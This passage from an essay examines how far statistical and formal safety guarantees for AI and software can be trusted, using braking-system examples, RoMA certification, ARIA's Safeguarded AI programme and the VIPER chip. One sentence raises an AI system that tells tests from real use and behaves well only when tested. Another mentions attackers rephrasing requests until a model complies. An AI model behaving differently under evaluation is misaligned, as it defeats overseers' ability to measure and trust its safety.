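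The proof is still useful because recordings of ordinary traffic can supply these drives before the braking system goes on the road, and developers can reuse the recordings for the next system. This works only if drivers around the new car treat it like any other.

Data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false in practice would also help, because a measured rate could then replace the assumed 1% chance of a flaw. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting this data, although engineers had used formal proofs for decades.

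### Harms outside the specification

The specification requires the car to stay a certain distance behind the one in front, but it doesn't cover the car behind. Suppose the braking system sometimes reacts to shadows, and other cars run into it from behind in 0.005 of drives. None of these collisions counts as a violation, so the limit of 0.001 is still correct, but the probability of harm of either kind could be as high as 0.006. Three million drives without a violation would reduce the limit to one in a million but wouldn't change how often the car is hit from behind. If the developer improved the result by making the car brake more readily, these collisions would probably become more frequent.

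Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They grade specifications from 0 to 7, and only Level 7 covers everything people might want in every context. The braking rule is at Level 3, which is for hand-written specifications of limited properties. A rule against collisions from behind is easy to add once somebody thinks of it. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because the harm depends on facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

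How safe an AI agent appears can depend heavily on the choice of specification. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of sixteen agents built on language models. The agents scored 68.4% for content safety but only 30.4% for behavioural safety. A developer who bounded only the probability of harmful text would miss much of the unsafe behaviour.

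Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single check is never enough, because the information needed arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms. Before it sets off, software can check the plan against the instructions and the house rules. It becomes clear only later whether a clinical procedure is under way in one of the rooms, and the safety of the robot's movements can be checked only while it moves. The probability of an unsafe visit can therefore be high even when there is a bound on the probability of an improper plan.

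### Different conditions and repeated runs

The limit of 0.001 also depends on the weather in the simulator. Suppose the braking system fails in 5% of foggy drives and never in clear weather. If 1% of the simulated drives are foggy, the violation probability is 0.0005, so the limit is correct. In a town where 20% of drives are foggy, the same system's violation probability is 0.01, which is ten times the limit.

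An assessor who knows about the fog can correct for it. For fog, the limit is the 0.095 from the 30 foggy drives, and the other 2,970 drives support one of about 0.001 for clear weather. Weighted for the foggy town, they give

$$0.2 \times 0.095 + 0.8 \times 0.001 \approx 0.02$$

with at least 90% confidence, as either limit could be wrong. The correction is possible only because the assessor recorded the weather and knows the town's climate. If the failures depend on something that nobody recorded, such as the angle of the sun, there is nothing to reweight.

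Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed GS AI. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) insist that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. They point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that there is no known way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

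He and colleagues warn that simulation can severely underestimate real risk for this reason, while real-world tests are slow, costly and dangerous. They suggest that developers estimate the distribution of weather conditions from records, since the weather doesn't depend on the car. People may react to the car or even try to make it fail, so the assessor should assume the worst behaviour from them that is reasonable given the law and knowledge of the domain. This makes the bound less sensitive to a wrong guess about people, although someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable.

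Conditions also change after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of powerful AI should assume this will happen, because using such systems itself creates new situations. They also note that a system able to tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test, which would invalidate any bound based on that test.

The simulated runs may have too little variety even if the simulator is accurate. Suppose the assessor took 30 traffic scenes and ran each 100 times with slight changes in speed. If these changes never affect the outcome, the 3,000 drives contain only 30 independent results, and the correct limit is 0.095 instead of 0.001. A file listing 3,000 clean drives would look the same whether or not the drives were independent, so an auditor needs to know how the assessor generated them. For agents built on language models, Bensalem and colleagues list as open problems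 how to estimate bounds from dependent records and how a certificate should weaken as conditions drift.

### The best result out of twenty

Suppose a company tests twenty braking systems, each of which violates the specification once in 1,000 drives on average. Each system has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 drives without a violation. Its 95% upper limit would then be 0.000998, slightly below the true value. The probability that at least one of the twenty gets such a result is

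$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If the company publishes only that result, readers will see a properly calculated 95% limit and have no way of knowing that, with twenty independent tests at this level, the company had up to a 64% chance of obtaining a wrong one.

The remedy is to disclose the number of tests and compute each limit at a higher confidence level. If each of twenty limits has 99.75% confidence, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 5%. A clean record of 3,000 drives then supports a limit of 0.0020 instead of 0.0010. For the best of a thousand tests, the limit would be 0.0033. Selecting among properly run tests therefore distorts a clean result by a factor of two or three, far less than a simulator without fog can.

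Repeatedly repairing and retesting one system can have the same effect as testing twenty separate systems. A developer finds a violation, changes the software and starts the test again, until one version completes 3,000 clean drives. If the changes help, the final version's result is justified. If they do nothing, the system has only had more attempts, and one that fails once in 1,000 drives has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident that a repair introduced no new fault is to run the software for a long time afterwards. The developer therefore can't simply count an earlier version's clean drives towards the limit for the new one.

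Selection within the model is harder to correct for. A developer may try several tyre models or traffic distributions and keep the one that seems most plausible, which can easily be the one with the fewest crashes. Ord and colleagues describe a tendency for people with several imperfect models to reach the answer they hope for, and they think it is as likely to affect people who want to show danger as those who want to show safety. No formula adjusts for these choices, because they are not independent draws and usually nobody counts them.

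### Failure rates too small to test

Some failure rates are so low that no feasible test could confirm them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion, a target familiar from aviation. That is one failure in about ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the target would take three times as long, even if no copy failed.

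Developers can fit a curve to the falling failure rate as they find and remove faults, and extrapolate from it, but reaching the target may still take impractically long. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli calculated that developers would have to remove 23 faults before the curve reached the target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Progress slows because faults that often cause failures show up early, and those that rarely do remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data on a command and control system in which the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

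Another shortcut is to multiply the failure rates of separate components. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million cases. About 3,000 trials of each detector without a miss would support the rate of one in 1,000, whereas testing the pair directly would take three million. But if all the misses occur in fog, which is present 1% of the time, and each detector then independently misses one pedestrian in ten, each still misses one in 1,000 overall, while both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. That is a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence for failure rates this low. Observing enough joint failures would take about as long as testing the pair directly.

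Simulation has become much cheaper since 1993, and three billion simulated drives may now be feasible for some systems. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged this in 2011, but observed that other doubts then matter more. The testing software might have a fault, or the program that checks each run for failure might miss some failures. Suppose three billion clean drives support a limit of one in a billion on the chance of failure per drive. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the program cannot recognise a kind of failure that occurs once in 1,000 drives, that possibility adds a risk of one in ten million per drive. This is a hundred times the limit, and running more drives would not reduce it.

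Littlewood and Strigini argue that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the software. A protection system with a few lines of code permits much stronger claims than an air traffic control network. But they found it discouraging that requirements were becoming stricter without the ability to check them improving to match. The protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B was required to have at most a one in ten million chance of failing each time it had to act. For a newer reactor design, the limit was one in a billion.

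## How have AI safety proposals worded their guarantees?

The target of one failure in a billion hours, which Butler and Finelli judged impossible to confirm by testing, appears again in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI. Developers would obtain a statistical certificate before deploying a high-risk system, such as one that brakes a car or decides who gets a loan. The certificate would state a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the system's true failure rate. Levy and Perl also call it an "ex-ante safety guarantee", meaning one given before the system is used.

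### A certificate in two stages

In the first stage, a public authority sets δ, the acceptable failure probability, and ε, the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate, such as sensor noise or small changes in the wording of a request. Levy and Perl insist that engineers alone can't determine either value. They compare δ to a speed limit, by which society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. The authority publishes both values before the test, so a developer can't choose a lenient threshold after seeing the results.

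In the second stage, an assessor tests the system with RoMA and gRoMA, two tools that Levy developed with other colleagues. RoMA starts from a single input, such as a photo of a pedestrian.

1. Make many copies of the photo, each with a random disturbance no larger than ε.
2. Run the neural network on every copy and record how much confidence it gives to its highest-scoring wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and test again.
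4. Fit a normal curve to the scores and calculate how much of it lies above a chosen confidence threshold. The result is the estimated probability that a random disturbance leads to a wrong answer.

gRoMA repeats this for a random set of photos from one category and averages the estimates. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin, since the assessor has tested only some of the possible photos. The system passes if the average plus the margin is at most δ.

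The procedure has some strengths. Anyone can repeat the test with the same two values, and a bad result would invalidate the certificate. A developer who materially changes the system has to test it again. The assessor doesn't need access to the network's internals, but does need its confidence scores, which a chatbot that returns only text doesn't supply.

### Pedestrians that the network never saw

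gRoMA uses only photos that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in a hundred in ordinary, undisturbed photos. Those photos never enter the calculation, so a car that overlooks 1% of pedestrians could still receive a certificate for a failure probability of one in a billion. The bound describes how often noise turns a right answer into a wrong one, which is much narrower than the "true failure rate" promised in the abstract.

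The disturbances are also random. Levy and Perl state that RoMA does not measure vulnerability to deliberate attacks, because it follows aviation standards in treating failures as natural accidents. This is reasonable for dirt on a lens, but less suitable for one of their motivating examples, a finding that minor changes in phrasing make leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time. People who want a harmful answer can deliberately rephrase their request until something works.

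### Extrapolating from near misses

RoMA needs few samples because it assumes that scores follow a normal curve. An assessor who only counted failures would need billions of disturbed photos to support a limit of one in a billion. RoMA instead measures near misses and extrapolates from them. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the threshold must be six standard deviations above the average score, but the highest score in a sample of 1,000 copies is usually only a little more than three standard deviations above the average. Any conclusion about scores beyond that depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

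Suppose that one disturbance in a million, perhaps a reflection in a particular spot, makes the network miss the pedestrian completely. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of including it. Without it, the scores could easily pass the normality test and give an estimate of one in a billion, a thousandth of the true rate. Levy and Perl write that if the samples miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, the result is "falsely certifying an unsafe system". The margin from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't help, because it only accounts for the choice of photos. If the estimate for every photo is too low, the average will be too low as well.

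Even if the scores follow a normal distribution exactly, an estimate this far from the average is very sensitive to errors in the standard deviation. A standard deviation calculated from 1,000 copies is typically off by about 2%, which is enough to double or halve a probability of one in a billion.

The normality test also offers less protection than it seems to, because passing it doesn't confirm that scores are normal. With a small sample, the test will usually detect only large departures from normality, so a developer who draws fewer copies is more likely to pass.

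If the scores fail the test even after the transformation, Levy and Perl suggest either checking every possible disturbance, which quickly becomes infeasible, or narrowing ε to a range in which the scores do look normal. For a language model, they suggest replacing random typing errors with substitutions based on meaning. The certificate would then no longer cover typing errors, which real users make all the time.

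Levy and Perl want the certificate to state what it leaves uncovered, and they say that high-risk uses may require full coverage or at least a documented acknowledgement of the gaps. However, changing ε after a failed test undermines the first stage, which was meant to fix the range in advance. The new range would also be chosen to suit the tool, with no particular reason to match the conditions in which people use the system. The authority could prevent this by deciding on any change itself, but the proposal leaves the choice to practitioners, based on the risk of the application.

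### Accurate to a tenth of a percentage point

Levy and Perl cite two comparisons between RoMA and exact results. The first involved aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for another program to calculate the exact failure probability. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. The second involved typing errors in text. In two cases, RoMA estimated that the model would withstand 94.44% and 93.94% of the errors, and the exact figures were 94.61% and 93.84%.

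These are good results for failure rates around 6%, and they support using RoMA where an authority would tolerate failure rates of a few per cent. But the second estimate for typing errors was too optimistic by 0.1 percentage points, an error a million times the size of the aviation target. A tool with errors this large can't distinguish a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that fails once in 10,000. The typing-error scores also weren't normally distributed, so Levy and Perl accept that RoMA could not have issued a formal certificate for them, however accurate its estimates were.

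### More than two quintillion photos

To illustrate the framework, Levy and Perl describe the certification of a camera for automatic emergency braking. They take over the aviation target of $10^{-9}$, and elsewhere they pair this target with a confidence level of 99%. They write that Hoeffding's inequality allows the developer to calculate the required number of samples in advance, but they don't give the number. Even if the estimated failure probability is zero for every photo, the margin has to shrink to $10^{-9}$, which requires

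$$n = \frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

The table compares this with the exact formula for tests with no failures, assuming a computer can process a million photos per second.

| Target at 99% confidence | Photos needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Time | Photos needed with the exact formula | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2.3 million | 2 seconds | 4,603 | Under 0.01 seconds |
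| One in a million | 2.3 trillion | 27 days | 4.6 million | 5 seconds |
| One in a billion | 2.3 quintillion | 73,000 years | 4.6 billion | 77 minutes |

The exact formula is less practical than it looks, because it works with counted failures and gRoMA averages fitted probabilities. To use it, the assessor would have to give up the normal curve, run the network on one disturbed copy of each photo and count the mistakes. They would also need 4.6 billion independent photos of pedestrians.

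Levy and Perl admit that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and they worry that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough. At a target of one in a billion, practically no network could pass. Even after a perfect score on a billion photos, the margin alone would be about 0.00005, so the best possible certificate would have a limit of one in 21,000.

The units also differ, because the aviation target is expressed in failures per hour, while RoMA estimates the probability of failure per disturbed photo. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If each picture had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in an hour would be about one in 9,300. Reaching one in a billion per hour would require a limit of roughly one in 100 trillion per picture.

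This conversion is too strict in one way, since a car that misses a pedestrian in one picture may detect her in the next and still brake in time. But consecutive pictures look alike, so misses are likely to come in runs. To convert from pictures to hours, the developer would need to know how misses cluster and how many in a row would keep the car from stopping in time. Levy and Perl don't address this step.

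Another weakness of their comparison with aviation is that it tells us little about whether sampling can certify a neural network to the same level as flight software. They point out that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the main standard for airborne software. As they explain, certification under this standard depends on a traceable development process, code review and similar checks. Nobody confirms the target by sampling flight software billions of times, so the safety record is evidence for careful engineering of code that people can read.

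### A case study without a certificate

The case study divides the total risk budget among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor, according to how often the car will encounter each. This is sensible, although testing these disturbances one at a time wouldn't reveal a failure that occurs only when there is glare on a scratched lens.

After that, Levy and Perl describe only how a developer would sample photos, check for normality, calculate the bound and receive a certificate if the bound were low enough. They name no network, state no number of photos and report no bound. They do call the study a "structured proof-of-concept" and leave certification of a real deployed system to future work. Yet they write in their conclusion that the framework, applied to an emergency braking system, "produces a concrete, auditable certificate".

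The paper contains most of the caveats a reader would need to understand what the method can do. In a section on threats to validity, Levy and Perl warn against "over-reliance on statistical certificates in production environments". They say that the true failure rate may exceed the certified limit, that industry has not yet adopted or thoroughly tested the tools, and that a badly chosen ε could lead to a certificate with little relation to actual safety. The abstract, however, calls the bound "definitive" and says the method works for arbitrary architectures, without mentioning the normal curve.

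A certificate based on the body of the paper would be much clumsier than "ex-ante safety guarantee", but an engineer could use it. After a perfect result on a billion photos, it might read: "If the scores follow a normal curve, with 99% confidence, random glare, scratches or sensor noise will make the network miss at most one in 21,000 of the pedestrians it would otherwise recognise in photos like those tested."

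### Proof with three error terms

Levy and Perl test the actual network, but a developer who tests a simulated car has to account for the difference between the simulation and the road. He and colleagues include this difference in their mathematics. They distinguish three approaches for robots and self-driving cars. Empirical evaluation runs the system in a simulator. Provable deterministic safety requires a proof that the system never fails. Their own approach, "provable probabilistic safety", requires a proof that the failure rate is below a threshold. They call it "as reliable as provable deterministic safety" and almost as feasible as testing in simulation.

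Their main theorem concerns the situations that a formal proof doesn't already cover. It says that the real failure rate in these situations is below the threshold θ if

$$\text{observed rate} + \text{Error}_{\Delta E} + \text{Error}_{\Delta\phi} + \text{Error}_{\Delta\pi} < \theta$$

The observed rate is the share of simulated runs that end in failure. The first error, $\text{Error}_{\Delta E}$, is the difference between this share and the true failure rate in the simulator. The second is the change in the failure rate when the real car replaces the simulated one. The third is the change when real roads, weather and traffic replace the simulated ones. The theorem is correct because the real failure rate can't exceed the observed rate by more than the sum of these three errors.

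Suppose a car completes 3,000 simulated drives without a violation. Its true violation rate in the simulator is then at most 0.001, with 95% confidence. If an engineer can show that the real car's brakes add at most 0.002 to that rate and that real traffic adds at most 0.003, the developer can claim a limit of 0.006 on the road, with the same confidence. Claiming 0.001 for the road would be misleading, because that limit covers only the simulator.

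He and colleagues say the second error is challenging to calculate and control and the third is hard to quantify, and they suggest research directions for both. Measuring these errors directly would be circular. Together, they account for the difference between the failure rate in the simulator and the failure rate on the road, so an engineer would already need to know the real failure rate, which the theorem is supposed to establish.

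One of their suggestions for the third error is to estimate how much more often each kind of scenario occurs in reality than in the simulator. That could correct for a simulator that produces too little fog, but not for scenarios it never produces. The tolerance for error is also tiny. He and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents would accept a crash rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ from self-driving cars. Proving that a car meets this threshold would require the three errors together to be smaller than one in two million.

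If nobody can bound the second and third errors, the developer has only a failure rate from a simulator, which is the kind of evidence that He and colleagues want to replace. They acknowledge that without a general framework for identifying and quantifying the errors, nobody can yet be sure that direct statistical methods will perform reliably in the real world. Their paper is useful as a research agenda, and its comparison with deterministic proof describes what they hope to achieve.

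Even if all the error terms were known, the comparison would hold only if the bound were sound. If the first error is estimated by sampling, the limit can be wrong in up to 5% of assessments at 95% confidence. He and colleagues suggest the central limit theorem as a straightforward way to calculate it. When no failures have been observed, this gives the textbook interval, which has zero width. They add that very rare failures would require an impractical number of samples, and they list several more efficient methods.

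Their wording is easier to justify for less ambitious targets. He and colleagues mention a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. About 30,000 attempts by a robot in a real warehouse, with no failures, would support meeting that threshold at 95% confidence. Without a simulator, the developer would have no second or third error to estimate, and would only need to argue that the attempts were independent and that the warehouse won't change much.

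### Harm made impossible

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a stronger claim in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. They want developers to build software and hardware that provably meet human requirements, so that certain kinds of harm become physically impossible, rather than to set a limit on the probability of harm. They reason that no amount of intelligence allows a system to do something provably impossible.

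A proof about a physical device depends on premises about how the manufacturer built it and which physical effects matter. Suppose a proof shows that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce any sequence on a list of dangerous ones. If the manufacturer installed the wrong chip, or if heating a component changes the machine's behaviour in a way the proof leaves out, the real machine might still produce one. A very intelligent adversary would presumably look for such errors and omissions.

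Tegmark and Omohundro end with a list of challenge problems, making clear that much of the work remains. They claim that advanced AI will soon make such proofs feasible. But because they speak of impossibility, they give readers no failure rate to compare with other risks and no indication of how likely the premises are to be wrong.

### From nuclear power to verified software

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that tries to turn such ideas into working tools. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme. In 2024, ARIA promised numerical safety guarantees for AI like those people expect of nuclear power stations and passenger aircraft. Dalrymple made the same comparison that November, in a statement from ARIA (2024). The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’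 to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) described the promise as "a probabilistic guarantee that no harm will result" from a particular action. A limit on the probability of harm differs from a guarantee of no harm because it allows some harm.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that would check another AI system before people relied on it. Some of the tools would help scientists write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, which people would audit. Others would search for a proof that the probability of an unsafe outcome is below a stated limit under every starting condition in the model. A simple, formally verified program would then check the proof. Dalrymple contrasted this with ordinary testing on a finite set of prompts, which gives "very little confidence" about prompts outside the set.

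His example specification allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI system had done nothing. The figure is only an illustration.

The comparison with doing nothing can hide harm. If nobody balanced an electricity grid, there would presumably be a blackout. Under this specification, an AI controller that caused a blackout would count as harming few people, because most of those affected would have lost power anyway.

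Dalrymple included several caveats. The bounds would depend on assumptions from the world model, the first demonstration of a learned controller would be in simulation, and the programme aimed for a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain. ARIA also quotes him as saying the aim was to build "guaranteeable domain-specific AI systems", which is far less than a guarantee for a general chatbot. He still described the goal as showing that the gatekeeper could be a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable applications.

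A later edition, also numbered 1.1, changed the subtitle from "Constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design". Dalrymple had realised that the original scope left out some approaches he wanted to explore, so he broadened it "beyond sound bounds" to include asymptotic guarantees, provided that developers combined them with an adversarial search for failures. The later edition also replaced the claim that one could verify whether a system satisfied its specification with the claim that one can quantify this "with at least asymptotic correctness".

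The later edition also allows a new type of certificate, a record of a randomised calculation. An auditor would check that the random numbers came from a trusted public source and that each step followed the rules. This would prevent a developer from rerunning the calculation until it gave a favourable answer. But if the method is only asymptotically correct, the auditor can't tell from an honest record how close the answer is to the true probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not count purely asymptotic results as strong guarantees, so the more modest subtitle suits the broader scope, although the text kept the phrase "quantitative safety guarantees".

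The programme changed much more in the following two years. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had also come to believe that the selection would more likely than not end without a successful team.

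ARIA then cancelled the planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current web page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not release high-risk AI openly. A gatekeeper reduces the overall danger much less if everyone can also use powerful models without one.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director and published a revised thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million for machine learning into software tools and now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

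| | First edition of version 1.1 | Later edition of version 1.1 | Version 2.0, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | Constructing guaranteed safety | Constructing safety by design | None |
| Main object of the guarantee | AI systems that control physical processes | AI systems that control physical processes | Software, control systems and models that AI helps to produce, with security software first |
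| Evidence | Proof of a limit on the probability of harm | Proof of a limit, or an estimate that converges to the right value | Machine-checked proofs and other certificates |
| Hoped-for effect | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | More secure software and infrastructure |

Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann gives doubts about the guarantees as a reason for the change, so the revision should not be read as a retraction. Ammann still promises "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety". But by cancelling the second round, the programme has given up its main planned test of the comparison with nuclear power and aviation. The revised thesis no longer includes that comparison. As the tools mature, Ammann hopes to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

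The revised thesis is also clearer about conditions. Ammann says a planning tool might produce output with guarantees "relative to a formal model", and that a stored theorem is true only if the proof checker and its axioms are right. One open problem she lists is how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in front of them and not another. In its current call for proposals, ARIA asks for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will try to break each verified system.

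The word "guarantee" is easier to defend for this kind of software, because a proof can cover the exact code that will run, without the model of other drivers that a proof about a car needs. Ammann also cites some evidence from practice. In an earlier programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by a test team on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Assumptions about the hardware and the attackers still have to hold, but engineers can list many of them and try to violate them.

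### The same people in a larger group

Tegmark and Dalrymple both contributed to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which is worded much more cautiously. It collects points of broad agreement from more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and Tegmark helped to plan it and coordinate the writing. It defines verification as providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, so a guarantee is only one possible result. Verification is only one part of assurance, which also requires people to choose an appropriate specification and to check that it meets users' and society's needs.

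Song and colleagues write that current science does not fully cover the risks of AI. They call quantitative risk assessment an important open research area that could reduce uncertainty and the need for large safety margins. They add that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. If researchers still can't measure many of the risks well, nobody can offer strong quantitative assurance about a frontier system as a whole.

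The Singapore document doesn't directly contradict the more confident proposals, because it is about general-purpose AI, whereas a braking camera or a warehouse robot has one job in a limited operating domain. The document also had to be worded so that a large and varied group could accept it, and it had no single method to promote. Levy and Perl, He and colleagues, and ARIA were each arguing for their own approach. That gives them a reason to choose stronger words, but it doesn't by itself make the wording safety-washing.

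## When does an overstated guarantee become safety-washing?

Safety-washing means presenting work or products as safer than the evidence shows, to the presenter's benefit. The word comes from "greenwashing", where a company makes itself look less harmful to the environment than it is. People in AI ethics were reportedly using the term "safety-washing" by 2018. It spread among AI safety researchers after a 2022 online essay applied it to a company that wanted to teach AI to use every kind of software and advertised this as the safest route to general intelligence.

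Greenwashing can do some good. A hotel sign asking guests to reuse their towels probably saves water, and it also cuts the hotel's laundry bill. Similarly, a braking system with a bound of 0.001 on its violation probability may well be safer than its competitors, but the developer is still safety-washing if its advertisement leads buyers to expect more than that bound supports.

### Capability presented as safety

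In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word more narrowly, to mean developers passing off improvements in general ability as progress in safety. To see how easily this could happen, they gave each of 26 chatbots a single capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it.

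The correlation was 78.7% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations often used to measure how well a chatbot meets human preferences. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the math scores on two American college entrance exams, which are meant to measure nearly the same thing. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. This is evidence that this kind of safety-washing is possible, but not that any particular company has done it.

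This meaning and the broader one can apply to different cases. Suppose a developer trains a larger network that recognises pedestrians better, and the limit on the braking system's violation probability falls from 0.002 to 0.001. Ren and colleagues might call this an ordinary gain in capability, but if the developer states the limit and its conditions, it has said nothing false about safety. Suppose another developer gets 0.001 from tests in a simulator without fog and advertises a guarantee for all weather. That is safety-washing in the broader sense, and detecting it requires comparing the advertisement with the test, because correlations between benchmarks would not reveal it.

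### Honest, careless or deliberate

A statistician who writes in a journal that conformal prediction "guarantees" 90% coverage is using a standard technical term. The usage is honest as long as the guarantee's conditions appear where the intended readers will see them. A brochure for hospitals that made the same claim would also need to explain that the 90% is an average over many calibrations.

An accuser can show careless overstatement just by comparing a claim with the evidence behind it. Levy and Perl call their bound "definitive" despite their own caveats, which is evidence of careless overstatement whether or not they believed their abstract.

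Deliberate misdirection is much harder to show, because it depends on what the presenter knew. Good evidence would be a warning the presenter received before advertising the guarantee, a caveat deleted from a draft, or the same wording used again after a correction. A motive isn't enough, since nearly everyone benefits from describing their own work favorably. People may also check a welcome result less carefully than an unwelcome one, and from outside this looks the same as an honest mistake.

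The definition of safety-washing requires a benefit but not an intent to deceive, so careless overstatement can qualify. But the word sounds like an accusation of dishonesty, so a critic who can show only carelessness would do better to call the claim overstated.

There appear to have been no prominent accusations in 2025 or 2026 that a statistical bound or similar quantified claim about AI was safety-washing. This is only weak evidence that such claims are sound, because few products carry one yet. For a well-documented case of an overstated guarantee, one has to go back to a British microprocessor of the 1980s.

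### "The mathematically perfect chip"

VIPER was a microprocessor for systems whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed it because no test can cover every combination of inputs and internal states in a chip. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), John Cullyer's team wanted to prove mathematically that the design was correct.

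They described the chip at four levels of detail. The top level specified what each instruction should do. The "major-state machine" broke each instruction into steps, the "block model" described the main components, and the lowest level gave the individual logic gates. A proof linking all four would show that the gates did what the specification required.

At the end of 1986, the VIPER team wrote that they had used formal methods to prove that the chip's gate-level design conformed to its specification. They made clear in the same paper that part of the proof was unfinished, but the press left that out. MacKenzie quotes *New Scientist* calling VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip" and *Electronics Weekly* calling it "failsafe".

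RSRE had hired Avra Cohn and others at Cambridge University to produce proofs that a computer could check. Cohn completed the first link in six months, using more than a million inference steps. She found errors in both descriptions, though they were minor and the manufactured chips didn't contain them. Cohn explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the same unevaluated expression stood for the arithmetic unit at both levels. The proof would therefore have succeeded even if VIPER's arithmetic unit added incorrectly.

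Her next proof was meant to link the specification directly to the block model. She stopped in 1988, after more than seven million steps, because finishing it would have taken much more work and been of little research interest.

| Link | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to major-state machine | Proof checked by computer | Complete, but silent about arithmetic |
| Specification to block model | Over seven million steps of inference | Incomplete |
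| Block model to logic gates | Simulation with over 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |
| Logic gates to physical chip | Physical tests, versions from different manufacturers | Beyond the reach of mathematical proof |

Cohn objected to promotional material that described "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. She pointed out that the specification didn't cover what happened when an operator reset the chip. She supported verification and praised the designers, but wrote that the word "verified" must "under no circumstances be allowed to confer a false sense of security".

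NASA commissioned an independent review from Computational Logic, a company in Texas. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", although engineers had simulated and checked it extensively. The arithmetic unit was a particular weakness because RSRE had simulated it only in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the complete 32-bit unit. Brock and Hunt had an interest in the outcome because their company was developing its own verified processor. But Cohn had reached a similar conclusion, and Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of their draft.

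By then, VIPER was a commercial product. In 1988 the government told Parliament that it expected to use VIPER in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). Charter Technologies, a small English company, bought licences to sell VIPER tools. In July 1990, *Computer Weekly* reported that an Australian company using VIPER in a railway signalling project worth A$12 million was threatening legal action for misrepresentation. The Ministry replied in the article that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words" and that nothing is absolutely fail-safe (reprinted in Windley, 1990, *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*). One of the manufacturers had asked for a meeting about what could be guaranteed for VIPER, and said the Ministry had cancelled it.

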